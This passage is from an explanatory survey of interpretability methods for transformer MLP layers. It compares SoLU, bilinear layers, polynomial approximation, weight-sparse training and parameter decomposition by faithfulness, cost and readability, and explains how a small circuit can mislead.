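Here z lists the values that would normally go into the activation functions, and the softmax is the function that also turns logits into probabilities. In a layer with four neurons, a feature that uses only one of them might give z = (4, 0, 0, 0). SoLU barely changes this vector, turning it into about (3.8, 0, 0, 0). A vector of equal length that uses all four neurons, (2, 2, 2, 2), becomes (0.5, 0.5, 0.5, 0.5) and loses three quarters of its length. This favors representing each feature with a single neuron.

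With this change alone, models performed like ordinary ones that were 30% to 50% smaller. With an added LayerNorm, a step that rescales the activations to a standard size, models with up to 50 billion parameters did about as well as ordinary ones.

Some of the researchers examined several hundred neurons for one to two minutes each, without knowing which model each neuron came from. They counted a neuron as interpretable if a single rule explained at least 80% of its strongest activations. SoLU raised the share of interpretable neurons from about 35% to 60% in models with up to 40 layers, but only from 33% to 42% in the largest model, which had 64. Neurons in the largest model may represent more sophisticated concepts, which take longer to recognize.

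However, the LayerNorm may have hidden some features. If SoLU shrinks a feature that uses many neurons, the LayerNorm can enlarge it again when nothing else is active, so the feature would be hard to notice in the activations before the LayerNorm. One of the researchers examined about a thousand passages for a neuron that responds to "left" and "right". After the LayerNorm, weak activations were much more often unrelated to these words. This was an informal check of one neuron, but Elhage and colleagues later became more pessimistic about their measure because it covers only strong activations. The SoLU result shows that a change in architecture can make some features much easier to see, as Cammarata also found when he retrained an image classifier, but it is weaker evidence that the layer as a whole became more readable.

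### Layers made of products

A bilinear MLP is a gated layer without the SiLU function. In *Bilinear MLPs enable weight-based mechanistic interpretability*, Pearce, Dooms and colleagues (2024) show that one can analyze such a layer directly from its weights. Its formula is

MLP(x) = Σᵢ (gᵢ · x)(uᵢ · x) wᵢ

The layer is still nonlinear because it multiplies two readings of the stream. To find out what makes it write in some direction a, such as the direction for a token, one can collect the weights into a single symmetric matrix:

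a · MLP(x) = xᵀQx, where Q = ½ Σᵢ (a · wᵢ)(gᵢuᵢᵀ + uᵢgᵢᵀ)

An entry of Q gives the contribution of the product of two entries of the stream. A symmetric matrix has perpendicular eigenvectors vₖ, which are directions that it only stretches, and each one has an eigenvalue λₖ. With these, the output becomes

xᵀQx = Σₖ λₖ(vₖ · x)²

This decomposition is exact, and each term depends on only one direction. If a few eigenvalues are much larger than the rest, a few directions account for most of the output.

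Pearce and colleagues give an example from a small model trained on children's stories. A feature in the layer's output raises the logits of words like "good" when the current token is a negation, such as "not", and the stream would otherwise favor a negative word. In a simplified version, n is 1 if there is a negation and 0 if not, while s is 1 if the stream favors negative words and −1 if it favors positive ones. If the output is n × s, then Q has zeros on the diagonal and 0.5 elsewhere. Its eigenvectors point along (1, 1) and (1, −1), with eigenvalues of 0.5 and −0.5, so

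ns = ¼(n + s)² − ¼(n − s)²

| n | s | ¼(n + s)² | ¼(n − s)² | Output |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 0 | 1 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0 |
| 1 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| 1 | −1 | 0 | 1 | −1 |

The two terms cancel unless both inputs are present. In the real model, the two largest eigenvalues were 0.62 and −0.66. An estimate using only these two directions had a correlation of 0.66 with the feature's actual activation.

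The researchers picked this example for its clarity, but they also tested other features in models with up to 335 million parameters. For most features, two eigenvectors gave a correlation above 0.75 on tokens where the feature was active. A correlation of 0.75 accounts for only about 56% of the variance. Although the formula for the layer is exact, the method still needs a dictionary of output directions to analyze, and these came from an SAE. When the researchers trained the SAE 16 times as long, the average correlation rose from 0.17 to 0.59, even though the loss recovered rose only from 60% to 66%.

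Using bilinear layers instead of SwiGLU raises the loss only slightly, at least in small models. A six-layer bilinear model reached a loss of 1.337, compared with 1.321 for a SwiGLU model trained on the same amount of data, and the losses were nearly equal when the two had the same training time. But the formula describes only one layer. Each bilinear layer can double the degree of the polynomial that the model computes, so 16 layers could produce a polynomial of degree 65,536, even without attention.

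Pearce and colleagues also converted an existing model, the 1.1-billion-parameter TinyLlama. They replaced SiLU with z / (1 + e^(−βz)), which equals SiLU when β is 1 and z/2 when β is 0. They then gradually lowered β from 1 to 0 while continuing to train the model. After 400 million tokens, its loss was about 0.05 nats higher than that of a copy they had trained further with SiLU. They expect longer training to narrow the gap. Even a small gap would not show that the converted layers work as the old ones did, because the training could have changed the computation.

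In one experiment with images, Pearce and colleagues found the rule that a classifier had learned, but not how the classifier computed it. The classifier came from a public challenge to work out its rule. They could not apply their method to it, so they trained a bilinear network on the same labels. This network had one large eigenvalue, and the eigenvector looked like a particular handwritten "1". Because squaring ignores the sign, the network accepted images that resembled either this "1" or its negative, which was the correct rule.

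### Approximating a layer with a polynomial

Belrose and Rigg (2025), in *Converting MLPs into Polynomials in Closed Form*, leave the trained network unchanged and calculate the polynomial closest to it. Their method assumes that the inputs follow a Gaussian distribution or a mixture of Gaussians. The averages needed for the best fit then have exact formulas, so the polynomial can in principle be calculated from the weights and the means and covariances of the inputs. A quadratic polynomial contains products of pairs of inputs, so researchers can analyze it with eigenvectors, as they do with bilinear layers.

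For a single ReLU whose input z is Gaussian with a mean of 0 and a variance of 1, the best quadratic is approximately

ReLU(z) ≈ 0.20 + 0.50z + 0.20z²

The best quadratic approximation explains about 97% of the variance in the neuron's activation. But if the neuron has a bias of −2, it fires on only about 2% of inputs, and the best quadratic explains only about 35% of the variance, because a parabola cannot stay flat for most inputs and then rise suddenly. The approximation is therefore likely to be worse for neurons that rarely fire, which include many of the readable neurons in language models.

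Belrose and Rigg tested the method on a network with one layer of ReLU neurons that classifies handwritten digits. Quadratic polynomials explained over 95% of the variance in its outputs on artificial data that resembled the digits. They also calculated a linear approximation of the network, which used ten directions. When they removed those directions from the images, the original network did no better than guessing, although people could still read the digits. The approximation had therefore captured something the original network relied on.

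They have not shown that this works for a language model. A full quadratic for one MLP layer of GPT-3's size would have about 930 billion coefficients, more than 700 times the layer's parameter count. One could study a few output directions at a time, but if a quadratic fits badly, higher-degree polynomials take too much computation to use instead.

### Training with most weights at zero

In an ordinary MLP layer, nearly every neuron connects to every entry of the residual stream. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues at OpenAI (2025) removed most of these connections while training small transformers on Python code. After each training step, they set all but the largest entries of each weight matrix to zero. They started with dense matrices and gradually kept fewer entries, until only about one weight in a thousand was nonzero in the sparsest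 models. A neuron with so few connections can't easily spread a concept over many parts of the stream.

They then wrote 20 simple tasks with two possible answers, such as whether a string should end with a single or a double quotation mark. For each task, an algorithm searched for the smallest circuit that kept the loss at 0.15 nats when everything outside the circuit was fixed at its average activation. These circuits were about 16 times smaller than those in a dense model with the same loss on ordinary code.

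The quotation mark circuit has only nine connections. One neuron in the first MLP layer detects an opening quotation mark of either kind, and another is positive for double marks and negative for single ones. A later attention head uses the first neuron to find the opening mark and copies the second neuron's information to the end of the string, where the model predicts the matching mark.

Another circuit predicts whether one or two brackets should close a list. It averages a signal for opening brackets over the preceding tokens, and a high average indicates a list inside another list. A long list lowers this average, so Gao and colleagues predicted that the model would mistake a long nested list for a simple one. The complete model made this mistake, and so did dense models of similar ability. This is better evidence for their description of the circuit than the circuit's size, because an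 incorrect description would probably not have predicted the mistake.

Training and running the sparse models takes 100 to 1,000 times as much compute as it does for dense models of similar ability. Some of this could be due to current methods, which leave many neurons that never fire, but the researchers do not expect sparse models to become as efficient as dense ones. Setting more weights to zero while keeping the total number of parameters fixed made the circuits smaller but the model less capable. When the researchers made the model larger with the same number of nonzero weights, the circuits became smaller and the model more capable. They had trouble keeping models readable beyond tens of millions of nonzero weights, and some units in the circuits still had several functions.

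These models therefore need far too much compute to pass the test. Superposition could explain this, because dense models would save compute by packing together what a sparse model keeps apart. However, sparse models might also be inefficient because they are hard to train and current hardware is built for dense matrices, so the extra compute is only weak evidence for superposition.

Circuits for 20 chosen tasks are also weak evidence about the rest of a model. Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, instead chose nonzero MLP weights at random. They removed each weight, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and asked a language model to write a short rule for when the weight matters. For example, if removing a weight raises the loss by 0.0010, and restoring it only where the rule applies cuts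 that increase to 0.0002, the rule captures 80% of the effect. If restoring it only elsewhere cuts the increase to 0.0009, the rule misses 10%. A rule passed if it captured at least 75% of the effect, missed at most 25%, and applied to no more than half of all tokens.

They tested one of OpenAI's sparse models, the dense model Pythia-70M, and two models Drori trained on simple stories. Drori's two models share an architecture, but about 98% of the weights in one are zero.

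| Model | Nonzero weights with a rule that reliably passed on new text |
|---|---|
| OpenAI's sparse model | 15% |
| Drori's sparse model | 9.6% |
| Drori's dense model | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M | 0.4% |

The comparison between Drori's models is good evidence that sparse training makes individual weights easier to describe. But most nonzero weights failed the test even in the sparse models. Many of those that failed hardly affect the loss, but even among weights with large effects, only about a quarter passed. A rule also describes only when a weight matters, not what it does.

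To study existing models, Gao and colleagues trained a sparse model together with "bridges" that translate its activations into those of a dense model and back. In one experiment, they changed the sparse model's signal for the type of quotation mark and used a bridge to make the corresponding change in the dense model, which became much more likely to predict the other mark. A similar experiment on when a line of code should end in a colon had a smaller effect. The two models seem to represent some of the same information, but they could compute it in different ways.

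### Splitting a trained model's weights

Researchers at Goodfire start with an ordinary trained model and divide its weights into simpler parts. Bushnaq, Braun and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Language Model Parameters*, call their method adversarial parameter decomposition, or VPD. A transcoder replaces an MLP layer with a different network, whereas the parts in VPD add up to the model's own weight matrices. The method works as follows:

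1. Write each weight matrix as W = Σ U_c V_cᵀ + Δ. Each subcomponent U_c V_cᵀ reads one direction, V_c, and writes another, U_c. The matrix Δ is whatever the subcomponents miss.
2. Train a second network to predict how important each subcomponent is at each token, as a number g between 0 and 1.
3. Multiply each subcomponent by a number between its g and 1. If g is 1, the subcomponent stays as it is. If g is 0, it can have any strength from none to full.
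4. Run the model with these changed weights and measure how much its predictions change. Choose some of the numbers at random, and search for others that do as much damage as possible.
5. Adjust the subcomponents and the second network to reduce the damage, while penalizing high importance values, subcomponents that matter on many tokens, and a large Δ.

For example, the matrix with rows (3, 1) and (1, 3) is the sum of 2(1, 1)(1, 1)ᵀ and (1, −1)(1, −1)ᵀ. If the input is (1, 1), the output is (4, 4), and all of it comes from the first part. The second part outputs zero because (1, −1) is perpendicular to the input, so removing it doesn't change this output.

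The method searches for damaging combinations because parts can cancel each other out. Suppose one subcomponent adds 5 to a logit and another subtracts 5. Removing both leaves the logit unchanged, so a simple test would find both unimportant, but removing only one changes the logit by 5. The search also rules out a decomposition with a separate part for every training example, which could reproduce the model's outputs without describing how the model computes them.

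Bushnaq and colleagues applied VPD to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters, leaving out the embedding and unembedding. The decomposition used about 10,000 subcomponents across the attention and MLP layers, fewer than the model's 12,288 MLP neurons. On average, 205 of them were important at a given token. The number of subcomponents in use hardly changed when up to four times as many were allowed, while transcoder features kept splitting as the transcoders grew. This makes it more likely that the subcomponents reflect the model and not the number allowed.

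The researchers also tested readability by asking a language model to pick out the one passage in a set that did not activate a given subcomponent. The model did about as well as it did with transcoder features, as long as the researchers ignored importance values below 0.1.

Several of the subcomponents in the MLP layers had clear functions. Some were active on the first character of an emoticon, such as the colon in ":)", but rarely on the same character elsewhere. The researchers changed what one of them writes so that the model would predict "o" next, as in ":o". This worked but also affected some other text. Ordinary fine-tuning on 947 examples produced the same change with fewer side effects. In another example, the model had to close an angle bracket after "< u , v". Removing two MLP subcomponents lowered the probability of ">" from 55% to 5% and raised the probability of other marks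 such as ")". These subcomponents seem to help choose the kind of bracket.

The decomposition reproduces the whole model less well. The original model had a loss of 2.71 nats. The table gives the loss with Δ removed, and how far through training the original model was when it reached the same loss.

| What the researchers kept | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| All subcomponents at full strength | 2.72 | 82% |
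| Unimportant ones at random strengths | 2.84 | 27% |
| Only those with an importance above 0 | 2.94 | 12% |
| Only those with an importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8% |

Removing the supposedly unimportant subcomponents thus raised the loss by about 0.22 nats. These subcomponents may make many small contributions, as the machine-bias account predicts, or the second network may have misjudged which ones matter. Removing combinations chosen to cause damage did much more harm, and a long enough search found combinations that made the model's predictions useless. The researchers would like the decomposition to withstand such removals better, but they don't know how much robustness to require. A search can also exploit interference that has no role in the model's normal computation.

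The researchers have not fully explained how the subcomponents work together, either. A subcomponent of an MLP layer's first matrix affects a subcomponent of the second matrix only through the neurons' activation functions. The researchers measured how strongly one subcomponent influences another on a particular prompt, but this doesn't give a general rule for how they combine. An early analysis suggests that the interactions are simpler than they could have been.

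### A small circuit can be misleading

The same study shows how a readable circuit can mislead. After "The princess lost", the model gives "her" a probability of 59%. When Bushnaq and colleagues looked for the subcomponents behind this prediction without searching for damaging combinations, they found a circuit of only six. One path carries the information that a princess is female, and another starts from "lost" and promotes pronouns.

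With only these six subcomponents, the probability of "her" rose to 90%, higher than in the original model. But when the researchers searched for the strengths of all the other subcomponents that would most hurt the prediction, the probability fell below 0.05%. The six can produce the right answer, but they can't suppress other parts of the model that favor different words. A circuit that also had to withstand this search had 150 subcomponents, and the probability of "her" in its worst case was 44%. The researchers did not try to explain all 150.

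They think the same problem probably affects many published circuits. This could include OpenAI's sparse circuits, because Gao and colleagues held everything outside a circuit at its average activation and did not search for damaging combinations. Removing a circuit badly harmed performance on its task, but that does not rule out the problem, since the six subcomponents for "her" also include some that the model needs. The successful prediction about long lists is more reassuring because it concerned the complete model. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that full confidence in their circuits would require a stricter test.

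### Comparing the approaches

The approaches do well on different measures:

| Approach | Faithfulness to an existing model | Cost | Readability |
|---|---|---|---|
| SoLU | Requires a new model | About the same as an ordinary model | More readable neurons, but possibly hidden features |
| Bilinear layers | Require a new model or further training | Slightly more data | Exact formula for each layer, but researchers must choose output directions |
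| Polynomials | Over 95% of variance in a small image classifier | Impractical beyond quadratics | Same analysis as for bilinear layers |
| Sparse weights | Require a new model, with two successful tests using bridges | 100 to 1,000 times the compute | Very small circuits for some simple tasks |
| VPD | Uses the model's own weights, but the loss rises by 0.13 to 0.31 nats when it removes or weakens unimportant parts | A long optimization, so far only for a small model | Readable parts, but about 150 for one prediction |

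Bilinear layers come closest to matching ordinary MLP layers with similar compute. Their computation can be written as an exact formula, but that formula still has to be turned into an explanation a person can use, and most of the examples people have understood are from image classifiers. Sparse models have the clearest circuits, but they need much more compute, so we can't conclude that ordinary models could be equally readable. VPD is more relevant to what existing language models do because it keeps their weights, but nobody has used it to explain a whole MLP layer.

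Researchers could combine these methods by searching sparse models for combinations of changes outside a circuit that stop it working. If the nine-connection circuit for quotation marks still worked when everything outside it varied, that would be much better evidence that a language model can do at least this task in a form people can read. If the circuit had to grow to hundreds of connections to keep working, much of its simplicity would have come from how researchers searched for it.
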